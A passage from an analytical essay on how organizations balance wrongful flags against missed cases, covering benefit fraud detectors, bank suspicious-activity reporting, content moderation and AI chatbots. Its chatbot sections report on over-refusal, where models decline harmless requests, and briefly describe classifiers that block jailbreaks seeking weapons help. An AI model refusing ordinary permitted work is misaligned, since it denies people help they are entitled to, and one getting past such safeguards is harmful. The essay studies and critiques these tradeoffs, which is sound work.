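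Pressure from above also favored finding fraud. The head of the National Audit Office had qualified his opinion on HMRC's accounts two years running, partly because of overpaid child benefit. An agency in that position has reason to want the overpayments down. HMRC also projected that the program would return £14 for every £1 it spent, far above the usual minimum of three to one. That calculation sets the fraud and error prevented against the cost of the work. A family's month without income doesn't appear in it, so removing a safeguard left the return looking as good as before. (By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, which is about £63 each.)

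HMRC's response to criticism fits the blame explanation better than its original decision does. It opened 5,240 enquiries in the week of October 20, 2025. By then newspapers, MPs and thousands of callers were complaining, and at the end of the month it stopped opening new ones. It restarted in March 2026 with 50 a week, restored the employment check and gave claimants a month's notice before any suspension. HMRC had known about the main flaw in the data from the beginning, so much of what changed between the two decisions was the level of public attention. But HMRC also learned new things from the complaints, such as how hard the long form was to complete and how often the data misled it about Northern Ireland, where 744 of the 826 claimants it investigated were eligible.

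The financial pressure remains. Marks expects the savings to fall short of the £350 million forecast in 2024. To limit the shortfall, HMRC is considering extending the period it checks for absences. It promises to exclude trips that ended before a family's award began, which would prevent one of the errors of 2025.

### Savings in Australia and penalties in Michigan

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, depended on an elementary arithmetic mistake. Officials took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and truthfully reported no income in the second half, the average came to A$1,000 a fortnight, so they appeared to have hidden that amount in every fortnight on benefits. Anyone who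 couldn't produce old payslips could end up with a debt. In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

The Royal Commission that investigated Robodebt reported in 2023 and traced the scheme to the large budget savings the government had counted on. It described public servants going to great lengths to oblige "ministers on a quest for savings". Department lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income this way did not comply with the law, but the proposal that went to the cabinet omitted the problem. The scheme's origin therefore fits a savings target combined with indifference to the people in debt. Blame avoidance came later. The commission found that officials had colluded to keep the scheme's lack of a legal basis from coming to light, and that a minister had abused his power by using claimants' personal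 information in the media to discourage criticism. As in the Netherlands, fear of blame seems to explain the scheme's persistence better than its origin.

In Michigan, the penalties for fraud gave the state's unemployment agency a financial incentive to flag claimants. In October 2013 the agency introduced software that compared claims with employers' records. When the software found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the claimant no longer checked. If the claimant did not answer within about ten days, the software could issue a finding of fraud without human review. State law allowed the agency to demand the money back with interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount, and the proceeds went into a state fund that helped pay for the agency's work. A wrongful flag could therefore bring in money, whereas a savings target only leaves out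 the harm that wrongful flags cause.

The agency stopped issuing fully automated findings in 2015 and then reviewed its past cases. By 2017 it had reversed 85 percent of about 40,000 findings that the software had made alone, and 44 percent of about 22,600 in which a person had some role. Human involvement evidently helped, but nearly half of those findings were still wrong. The official record contains little evidence that anyone in Michigan feared a scandal about missed fraud. Penalties, automation and a default that treated people who did not respond as guilty are enough to explain the result.

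### The British benefits department's answer and its new test

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) hasn't had an inquiry of this kind into its fraud models, so there is much less evidence to judge it by. As the first section described, the MP Ben Spencer asked the department how many of its AI models' referrals investigators had upheld, and how the results differed between groups with legal protection from discrimination. The department's October 2026 answer, on UK Parliament's website, addressed neither question. It gave no figure for honest people flagged by mistake, though it did report that benefit fraud stands at 2.2 percent, down from a peak of 3.0 percent in 2021–22.

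One would expect that imbalance from an organization whose overseers ask mainly about missed cases, though here an MP had asked about wrong flags. The department may have been avoiding an embarrassing number, or it may not have the number, since it counts every refusal by a reviewer as a correct flag. The IMA, the regulator that monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain, considered whether the department's model for benefit advances discriminated by nationality. It closed the matter in August 2026 with no further action, according to the IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026).

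In its fairness assessment, the Department for Work and Pensions has defended that model as a middle course between doing nothing about fraud and making every applicant prove everything before any money is paid. HMRC made a similar comparison when it judged its travel checks better than asking all claimants to reconfirm their eligibility periodically. Almost any targeted system seems mild compared with checking everyone, so a more useful comparison would have been with the same system at a higher threshold, or with a month's notice.

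The model the department was testing in November 2026, according to IBTimes UK, is meant to choose claims for targeted case reviews, in which staff check whether an existing Universal Credit claim is correct. For *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 people who had been through a review. They expect the review program to reach millions of claimants in the coming years. At that scale, even a small rate of wrongful flags would affect many people.

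The department says that staff will make all the decisions. At HMRC, staff also made each decision to suspend child benefit, and about 14,400 eligible families still lost payments. Reviewers protect honest claimants only if they have the time and records to clear them before the department acts. The harm also depends on whether payments continue during the review. For a family on Universal Credit, an unnecessary review might mean a worrying few weeks of finding documents, while a suspension could leave them without money for rent.

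## Banks, online platforms and AI developers

Benefit agencies answer to auditors, journalists and legislators. Companies usually face blame through fines, lawsuits or bad press, and managers can estimate what these will cost. Unlike agencies, companies may also lose customers they wrongly flag, which gives them a reason for restraint. The strength of that reason depends on how much the customer is worth to the company and whether the customer learns what happened.

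### Why heavy fines can make banks' reports useless

American banks must send a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, when they suspect that a customer is laundering money. A bank risks a fine if it fails to report a customer and prosecutors later prove the laundering, but if it reports an honest customer, it pays only the cost of filing. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) presents a formal model of what banks do under these rules.

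In the model, a bank can pay to monitor a transaction and then sees a signal that is either high (suspicious) or low. As an invented example, suppose one transaction in ten is laundering and the signal is right 90 percent of the time. If the bank reports only high signals, half of its reports are correct, and only 1.2 percent of the transactions it doesn't report are laundering, so investigators know where to look. If the bank reports everything, only 10 percent of its reports are correct. That is the same as the rate among all transactions, so the reports don't help investigators decide where to look.

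The size of the fine determines which of these the bank does. Suppose filing a report costs $100, monitoring costs $50, and the government uncovers a tenth of the laundering that banks don't report.

| Fine for unreported laundering | What the bank does | Share of reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Below about $7,600 | Doesn't monitor or report | No reports |
| $7,600 to $82,000 | Reports high signals | 50% |
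| Above $82,000 | Reports everything | 10% |

The model predicts that the highest fines lead to no more prosecutions than if banks reported nothing. A bank reports a transaction when the chance that it is laundering exceeds the cost of filing a report divided by the fine the bank expects for unreported laundering. If filing costs $1,000 and the fine is $1 million, the bank reports any transaction with more than a 0.1 percent chance of being laundering. It does not consider the harm to honest customers or the investigators' wasted time.

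Takáts recommends lower fines, or a fee that banks pay for each report. With a $100 fee, the bank in this example wouldn't start reporting everything until the fine passed $164,000, twice the threshold without the fee. He also concludes that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government would then investigate harder and a bank would be more likely to be caught. Cheaper technology makes the problem worse, because if software cut the cost of filing to $10, the bank would report everything once the fine passed $8,200.

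The American record was consistent with the model. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports that banks and similar institutions filed each year grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Estimates of the amount laundered barely changed, yet prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN complained in 2005 that banks increasingly thought the way to avoid trouble was to file more reports, whether or not the conduct was suspicious.

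But prosecutions peaked three years before FinCEN imposed its first such fine, although other penalties for laundering offenses were already rising. Federal investigators' priorities also changed after September 11, 2001, which could have reduced laundering prosecutions regardless of how good the reports were.

Evidence from Italy is more favorable to enforcement. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, found that inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with action. The increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This finding can fit Takáts's model, which also predicts that pressure improves reporting by banks that had been doing too little, as Italian banks may have been.

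### How many alerts and reports lead anywhere

Banks' software raises far more alerts than staff turn into reports. For *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 banks, which reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017. The banks filed some 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or four for every 100 alerts. At the median bank, only 4 percent of the reports led to a follow-up request from law enforcement.

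More recent official figures cover reports but not alerts. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports that year, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a lower total for the calendar year, 4.1 million, but faster growth, at 8 percent. The FBI's figures for five of its programs link their subjects to about 20,000 of the fiscal year's reports, or 0.4 percent.

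That percentage understates the reports' value, because other agencies use them too and a report may become useful years later. About a tenth of the investigations opened by the tax service's criminal division began with a suspicious activity report. Agencies also ran nearly 64 million searches of FinCEN's whole database, which includes routine reports of large cash transactions. The reports are therefore far from worthless, which is the extreme case in Takáts's model.

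None of these figures shows how many reports were about people who had done nothing wrong. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, accuses FinCEN of illegally withholding data needed to evaluate the system. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal 2025, nearly all of it on TD Bank, but no rule penalizes a bank for reporting too much.

### American attempts to reduce defensive reporting

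The US government now largely accepts the diagnosis. In September 2025, Treasury Under Secretary John K. Hurley said that regulatory pressure had produced more and more reports of little use (*Remarks by Under Secretary for Terrorism and Financial Intelligence John K. Hurley*, 2025). He said that a bank that reduces its false positives by using AI should be "celebrated, not written up", and that bank examiners also had incentives to protect themselves with paperwork.

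The next month, FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued jointly with the banking regulators, listed several things banks don't have to do. They don't have to report a customer merely because a transaction is close to $10,000, the level above which they must report cash transactions. They don't have to review a customer again after filing a report. FinCEN had suggested in 2000 that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days, and people came to read this as requiring a separate review.

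Banks also don't have to document a decision not to file. FinCEN had only encouraged such documentation, but Hurley said banks felt they had to produce more and more of it. The paperwork gave unsure employees a reason to file, since a report was safer to show an examiner than a memo explaining why there wasn't one.

A proposed rule goes further by limiting when regulators could take certain actions against a bank that has properly established a program against money laundering. They could do so only for the most serious failures in running the program, according to FinCEN (2026). The Federal Reserve proposed a similar rule in July 2026, focused on "significant or systemic" failures, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly (2026 Q3)* (2026). This approach resembles Takáts's suggestion of a "safe harbor", a period in which banks that report well face no fines.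 The proposed protection would not cover a bank that breaks the law deliberately. In August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for willful violations, its largest penalty against a securities broker.

If fines cause defensive reporting, the number of reports should fall after such a rule takes effect, even if laundering continues at the same rate. If the number keeps growing, cheaper monitoring and filing would be a more likely cause.

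### Closed accounts

A bank can also protect itself by closing a customer's account. *Understanding Debanking* (Anthony, 2026), a Cato Institute study, describes banks that close accounts after filing too many reports on a customer. A bank that keeps a customer who turns out to be a criminal may face a fine of hundreds of millions of dollars.

Suppose an account earns a bank $200 a year, and the bank could be fined $100 million for keeping a money launderer as a customer. The bank then gains by closing the account if the yearly chance that it leads to such a fine is more than one in 500,000. The customer may lose far more than $200, for instance if a business can't pay its staff, but the bank doesn't bear that loss. The prospect of losing customers therefore does little to stop a bank from closing accounts when each one brings in little money.

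Anthony concludes that government pressure causes most account closures, and that closures motivated by politics or religion are rare. He cites a Reuters review which found that only 35 of 8,361 complaints about closed accounts mentioned politics, religion, conservatives or Christians. The review is better evidence for the second claim than for the first, because banks must keep suspicious activity reports secret and most customers can't know whether one led to the closure. Anthony also classifies a closure as governmental whenever the cost of complying with the law contributed to it, which makes that category large by definition.

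An executive order in August 2025 made some account closures riskier for banks. It told regulators to investigate banks that drop customers for their political or religious beliefs and to consider penalties, according to Goodwin's *Executive Order Takes Aim at “Debanking”* (2025). Woods Rogers' *“Fair Banking” Executive Order Directs Federal Regulators to Address Debanking* (2025) reports that the regulator of national banks then said such closures could count against a bank that wants to open branches or merge. If the complaints Reuters reviewed are typical, these penalties would apply to well under 1 percent of the closures people complain about. A bank would still risk little by wrongly closing the account of a shopkeeper who deposits a lot of cash.

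The same order gave regulators 180 days to remove "reputation risk" from their rules and guidance. This change could matter more, because regulators had been telling banks to manage reputation risk, which is almost the same as institutional risk. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation once listed 30 kinds of business, most of them legal, that might damage a bank's reputation.

In September 2026, regulators also clarified that a bank may tell customers that a closure might relate to suspected fraud, and may ask where their money came from, according to Morrison Foerster's *Regulators Clarify* (2026). The bank still can't reveal that it has filed a report. Customers who know what the bank suspects can try to correct it, so more wrongful flags should be discovered.

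### Germany's law on illegal posts

A law that penalizes a platform only for leaving illegal posts online gives it an incentive much like a bank's. A single post earns the platform a tiny fraction of a cent, so deleting it is cheaper than accepting even a small risk of a fine. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 (NetzDG) seemed likely to have this effect. It required large platforms to delete "obviously illegal" content within 24 hours of a complaint, with fines of up to €50 million. Leuzinger, writing for the think tank The Future of Free Speech, argues that platforms facing such a law would rather delete too much than risk a fine.

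The first studies did not find mass deletion. The Counter Extremism Project's *Germany's NetzDG* reports that Facebook removed 21.2 percent of the content that people complained about under the law, and Twitter 10.8 percent. It concludes that the law did not force platforms to "take down, ask later". One reason may be that platforms faced fines for systematic failures in handling complaints, so a single wrong decision carried little risk.

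These removal rates don't show whether platforms removed too much, because they don't measure how many of the posts were illegal. If 5 percent of the posts that users complained about on Twitter were illegal, more than half of its removals were mistakes. If 20 percent were, Twitter missed many illegal posts. When the first figures came out, HIIG, a German internet research institute, noted that supporters and critics of the law each interpreted them in line with their own views.

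The rates also leave out posts that platforms deleted under their own rules. According to the Counter Extremism Project, Facebook made the legal complaint form difficult to fill out and preferred to remove content under its own vaguer community standards. A platform could avoid fines by enforcing its own rules strictly.

A later study, described in Tech Policy Press' *Most Comments Deleted From Social Media Platforms in Germany, France and Sweden*, found that only a small percentage of deleted comments were illegal. The rest were not necessarily deleted by mistake, since platforms also ban legal content such as spam and some insults. Most deleted comments were also legal in Sweden, which had no equivalent of NetzDG, so the German law can't be the main reason platforms delete legal comments.

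The law does seem to have reduced the other error. In *Combating Online Hate Speech*, Andres and Slivko (2021) estimated its effect by comparing German Twitter with a group the law didn't affect, before and after it took effect. Hateful content in tweets about sensitive migration topics became less common and less intense. They measured hate speech that was still visible, so this doesn't show how much legal speech disappeared with it.

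Together, the studies give only weak support to the prediction that one-sided penalties lead platforms to remove too much content. The EU's Digital Services Act has since required platforms to publish error rates for their automated filters, figures that earlier researchers didn't have.

### Meta raises its threshold

In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, did the opposite and raised the threshold at which its filters removed posts. It limited automated enforcement to severe violations, such as terrorism and drugs, and said it would act on lesser ones only after a user reported them. It would also require "a much higher degree of confidence" before its systems removed a post, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

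When it announced the change, Meta estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 might have been mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says the company then halved its mistakes in the United States within a quarter. The table adds figures from Meta's reports, as cited in Particle.news' *Meta’s Free-Expression Shift Slashes Content Takedowns as Harmful Posts Increase* and *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*. Prevalence is the estimated share of content views that go to violating posts, so it reflects violations that Meta missed.

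| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed in a quarter | nearly 2.4 billion (late 2024) | about 1.6 billion (early 2025) |
| Share of removals that were mistakes | 10–20% (December 2024) | about 10% on Facebook, up to 13% on Instagram (third quarter of 2025) |
| Prevalence of violent content on Facebook | 0.06–0.07% (late 2024) | 0.09% (early 2025) |
| Prevalence of bullying on Facebook | 0.06–0.07% (late 2024) | 0.07–0.08% (early 2025) |

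By the third quarter, Meta reported that weekly mistakes had fallen by more than 90 percent worldwide, but the share of removals that were mistakes had at best roughly halved. Both can be true only if Meta was removing something like 80 percent less than before, and removals had fallen by only a third in early 2025. Either removals kept falling sharply after that or the figures cover different kinds of content. Either way, Meta reduced its mistakes mainly by removing less, rather than by getting much better at telling harmless posts from harmful ones. It still wrongly removed at least 52 million posts in the third quarter.

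The higher threshold also led Meta to miss more violations. Meta says prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of violation, but violent content rose by more than a third from a low base.

The political pressure on Meta had changed, though nothing suggests that bullying or graphic violence became less harmful that winter. For years legislators and journalists had criticized the company mainly for what it left online. Then Donald Trump won the presidential election in November 2024. He had accused Meta of censoring conservatives and threatened its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with prison. Zuckerberg called the election "a cultural tipping point" toward speech when he announced the new policy. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* interprets the policy change as giving Trump what he wanted.

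The blame-avoidance explanation predicts this, though Meta had other reasons to change. If a tenth or more of its removals were mistakes, it had grounds for a higher threshold whoever was president. Moderating fewer posts is also cheaper. Meta rewrote its rules at the same time to permit some insults it used to ban, so removing those insults became a mistake, and they no longer counted toward prevalence. Its continued strictness about terrorism and drugs is consistent with both concern about harm and fear of blame, since nobody was criticizing it for removing too much terrorist content. The timing is the best evidence that blame contributed. Meta had been making these mistakes for years, and it changed its policy after people who objected to them came to power.

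### Chatbots that refuse harmless requests

AI developers face the same choice when they train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests. A wrongful flag here is an over-refusal, in which the chatbot declines a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. A missed case is an answer that helps someone do harm. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2024) tested chatbots on 250 safe questions that sound unsafe, such as how to kill a Python process, a routine task for programmers. Meta's Llama 2 refused more than a third of them.

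Making a model stricter tends to increase over-refusal. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang et al., 2025) tested 32 models and found that those that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. The rank correlation was close to 0.9, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Unlike a benefit claimant, a user can see a refusal immediately, complain about it and switch to a competitor. Competition therefore gives developers a reason to reduce over-refusal. Anthropic said in February 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 45 percent fewer unnecessary refusals than the model before it. In a test that May, Claude Opus 4 refused 0.07 percent of harmless requests. These are the company's own figures, and results depend heavily on the questions, because a model that answers nearly every ordinary request may still refuse many borderline ones.

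### What the developers tell their models

Anthropic's constitution, which it published in January 2026 to describe how Claude should behave, says that unhelpful answers have real downsides and shouldn't be treated as a safe default. It lists forms of excessive caution, such as citing unlikely harms or assuming bad intent on thin evidence. Anthropic also avoids some rigid rules out of concern that a defensive rule might make the model defensive in general. For example, a model that had to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this didn't serve the user, might learn that it is the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to.

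The constitution also asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to harm others. Others are fine to answer even if most senders mean harm, because the answer could do so little damage. By the threshold formula, refusing at one in a million implies an error-cost ratio of about a million to one, while answering when most senders are malicious implies a ratio below one. The constitution varies the ratio with the harm at stake, as an organization that cared only about preventing harm would.

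But it doesn't exclude blame altogether. Claude is supposed to weigh the legal, financial and reputational harm that its behavior could cause Anthropic, though the company's interests should get no other special weight. The 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, also listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, so a needless refusal is a failure at the model's main task. The company's reputation is not among the five values, but OpenAI still sets firm boundaries that the model must respect, and fear of blame could influence where it draws them. Both documents describe intentions, and a model's error rates may not match them.

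### A lawsuit, stricter rules and a partial retreat

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and given him information about methods. The same day, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Over the following weeks it announced parental controls and a system to estimate users' ages.

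On September 16, hours before Adam's father testified to a Senate subcommittee, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT would not discuss suicide with teenagers, even for creative writing. If a user's age was uncertain, ChatGPT would apply the rules for under-18s. OpenAI openly chose to apply those rules to some adults so that it would miss fewer minors.

Altman partly reversed course on October 14. He wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, which had made it less useful to many people without mental health problems. He said the company had reduced the serious risks and had new tools, so it could now relax the restrictions in most cases. The stricter rules for teenagers remained.

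The danger was real and extended well beyond one case. OpenAI estimated that October that 0.15 percent of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. But the danger had existed before the lawsuit, and the timing of the announcements suggests that scrutiny at least hastened the response. The retreat seven weeks later could mean that the company relaxed as attention faded, or that parental controls and better detection had made blanket caution unnecessary. OpenAI's own tests partly support the second explanation, since a new version of its model behaved as intended in 91 percent of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent.

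The family's amended complaint alleges that OpenAI loosened its rules before Adam died by replacing an instruction to refuse conversations about self-harm with one to keep talking and offer support. The change may have been a way to hold users' attention, as the family says, or a reasonable attempt to avoid another harm, because a flat refusal may leave a person in distress with no help. It is therefore harder to decide which setting is cautious here than in fraud detection.

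### When strict safeguards answer a real danger

The developers' best argument for strict settings is that some rare requests could lead to mass harm. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to stop people from tricking Claude into helping with chemical and biological weapons. The first prototype blocked attacks well but refused too many harmless questions. In automated tests, a later version cut the success rate of such attacks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, while refusing an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary conversations.

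Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day and ten of them are serious attempts to get help with such a weapon. The filters would stop about eight of those attempts and wrongly refuse 38,000 harmless requests. That would be worthwhile if letting one attempt through were at least 4,700 times as bad as refusing one harmless request, which is easy to believe if the answer would help someone build the weapon. By January 2026 Anthropic reported that a newer version refused only 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic. If it stopped as many attempts, the ratio needed to justify it would be about 600. A better filter can therefore make choosing a ratio less difficult, whatever the company's motive for building it.

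Hacking became a similar concern in 2026. That April, Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. That same month, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

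A programmer whose harmless question triggers these safeguards gets a worse answer instead of a refusal. Because a wrongful flag does less harm, a lower threshold is justified. Similarly, HMRC's unreliable travel data would have done less damage if HMRC had given people a month's notice before suspending their benefit. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to accept these errors, because the safeguards let it sell a model that it might otherwise have had to keep restricted.

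## Rules that make organizations state and justify the balance of errors

Few of the organizations described so far wrote down how much worse they thought one error was than the other. Philadelphia's probation department did, which let an outsider show that its model didn't match the ratio it had stated. Several laws and proposals would make organizations explain themselves before they deploy a system. Some would reveal the error-cost ratio itself, but most would reveal only facts that bear on it.

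### A duty to explain lopsided errors

Cofone and Strandburg propose a staged disclosure rule. An organization that uses a system for socially important decisions would routinely publish the system's error profile, the method used to estimate it, and how favorable and unfavorable decisions fall across demographic groups. If the errors were lopsided, or fell differently on different groups, the organization would have to justify the imbalance. If it couldn't, it would have to disclose more about how the system works. An unexplained asymmetry would create a rebuttable presumption that the organization was serving itself.

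Because the article names errors from the standpoint of the person judged, its "false positive" is a missed case for a fraud detector. (It isn't consistent about this. When it discusses PredPol, a crime-prediction program, "false positive" means a wrongful flag.)

Scrutiny would depend on how often the system makes errors. If both kinds of error are rare, Cofone and Strandburg see little reason to suspect self-interest. If both are common, they would require nearly full disclosure unless the organization had a good excuse, such as using the system as a cheap first screen before a careful review. For systems in between, they look for asymmetries, including ones that an overall error rate hides. COMPAS, the risk assessment used in Wisconsin, had similar overall error rates for Black and white defendants, but more of its wrongful flags fell on Black defendants and more of its missed cases benefited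 white defendants.

These rules allow an organization to treat one kind of error as worse than another, which is sometimes right. Criminal law, at least in its rhetoric, treats punishing one innocent person as worse than letting ten guilty people go. Refusing food stamps to a family that needs them almost certainly does more harm than giving them to a family that doesn't, so a food stamp program should tolerate more wrongful awards than wrongful refusals. An asymmetry can also be reasonable if one error is much easier to prevent. The rules require the organization to give such a reason so that others can judge it.

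For further disclosure, an organization could describe its training data and monitoring publicly but show the model only to an independent auditor, an expert agency or a court. Cofone and Strandburg concede that these intermediaries may have interests of their own, and that it matters who pays the auditor. They see no such need for secrecy about error profiles, because a fraudster can't learn from an error rate how to beat a model, and a competitor can't learn how to copy it. If they are right, the Department for Work and Pensions could publish the number of honest claimants its advances model flags without helping anyone to cheat.

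The proposal is a legal argument and has no record of results to judge it by. It also has a technical weakness. Cofone and Strandburg expect errors to be symmetric if they occur at random, and they treat asymmetry as the clue that they do not. But when the problem is rare, an agency that weighs both errors equally will still have very lopsided errors, as the invented agency from the section on models, with 2,000 frauds among 100,000 claims, illustrates.

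| | Errors weighted equally | Missed case weighted ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Share of frauds missed | 60% | 10% |
| Share of honest claimants flagged | 0.5% | 8% |
| Missed cases | 1,200 | 200 |
| Wrongful flags | 490 | 7,840 |

The agency with equal weights looks suspicious if judged by its error rates, while the one with a ratio of ten looks nearly balanced. The error counts give a different impression, and Cofone and Strandburg allow a profile to use either. A regulator who looked only at the rates could easily question the wrong agency. The rule should therefore also require agencies to report the threshold and the results for cases just above it, so that anyone could estimate the implied ratio.

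### Choosing a ratio in the open

Medicine has a method for comparing models without first agreeing on a ratio. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced it in 2006 as decision curve analysis. It starts with a question doctors can answer, such as how many biopsies they would do to find one cancer. A doctor who says ten accepts nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found, which is a ratio of 9 and a threshold of 10 percent.

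The analysis then gives a model a score, its net benefit, at that ratio:

net benefit = (correct flags − wrongful flags / ratio) / number of people

Flagging nobody always scores zero. Researchers repeat the calculation for every ratio a reasonable person might choose and plot the results as a curve, next to the curve for flagging everyone. If one model scores highest across the range, people who disagree about the ratio can still agree on the model. If the curves cross, the best choice depends on the ratio, and readers can see where it changes.

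For Philadelphia's murder model, at the officials' ratio of ten, the bracketed part of the formula is 147 − 2,193/10, or about −72, so a decision curve would have shown the problem.

Decision curves are now common in studies of medical prediction models, so the method is practical. But their popularity doesn't show that doctors who see them choose better thresholds. An agency could also publish a sound curve and then pick the threshold that best protects its leaders.

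Somebody therefore still has to choose the ratio, and the answer depends on who is asked and how. Philadelphia's researchers asked only officials. In a more careful study, researchers would also question people who might be flagged, keeping the two groups separate and asking both before they saw what the model could do. They would ask how much of each kind of error participants would accept to reduce the other, because the starting point may affect the answer. They would then show participants how many people would be flagged under each answer and let them revise it.

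The agency should publish the spread of answers as well as the average, because answers can vary so widely that the average describes almost nobody's view. In a survey published in the BMJ in 2000, Lisa Schwartz and colleagues asked 479 American women how many false alarms in breast screening would be reasonable for each life saved. Sixty-three percent considered 500 or more acceptable, and 37 percent would have tolerated 10,000 or more.

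Citizens' panels give people time to learn about the errors before they answer, and this can change their minds. In a New Zealand citizens' jury on breast screening, reported in 2008, most of the eleven women, all in their forties, initially favored a government program for women their age. After hearing from experts, they voted ten to one against it, citing the test's inaccuracy and potential for harm. Eleven people are too few to represent a country, and the choice of experts can sway them. But if informed people answer so differently from uninformed ones, an opinion poll is a poor way to set an error-cost ratio.

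### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam consulted widely about a fraud detector and measured its errors before using it. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to screen welfare applications. It would replace caseworkers in deciding which applications go to investigators, who can demand bank statements and make unannounced home visits. More than half of the existing investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer applications while finding more errors, and projected savings of €2.4 million a year, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

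The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, criticized it, and the city dropped age and some other variables in response. The city went ahead even though the council called in March 2022 for the whole project to stop. The council argued that screening everyone this way was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

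Amsterdam thought carefully about how wrongful flags should be distributed across groups. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyzes data from the city and gives these figures for the original model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
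| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who should have passed | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong, but non-Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged. The city decided to equalize the share of each group's applicants who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted needless investigations to fall equally on each group. It reweighted past cases in the training data until this share was almost equal for applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities. Other gaps then widened, including one between full-time parents and everyone else.

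All of this concerned how to distribute the wrongful flags. None of the measures in the table specifies how many wrongful flags are worth accepting to catch one more faulty application, so a model could satisfy the city's fairness test with almost any relative weighting of wrongful flags and missed faulty applications.

The threshold, which does determine the balance between the two errors, seems to have received less attention. Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56. If the score were a true probability, that threshold would imply that a missed case was about 0.8 times as bad as a needless investigation. But more than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, while caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people in practice. If half of the training cases and 7 percent of real ones deserved investigation, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a probability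 of about 9 percent, and the threshold would imply that a missed case was about ten times as bad. These assumptions are rough, but they show how a published threshold can mislead. The city's threshold appeared to favor applicants slightly but may have strongly favored catching errors in practice, though nothing suggests that anyone intended this.

The 2023 pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model mostly increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. Women were 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants now fared worse than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low and that raising it would easily have reduced the excess flags, though not the new bias.

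The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favorable account, in which wrongful flags fell and the test for bias was inconclusive. The Lighthouse Reports account is more convincing because it includes the underlying counts. Lighthouse Reports also points out that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had no direct comparison.

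Consultation changed which facts about people the model used, but there is no sign that it changed the threshold. It also came after the city had decided what to predict. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. A fraud detector doesn't count these people, although they are missed cases too.

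### Legal duties in late 2026

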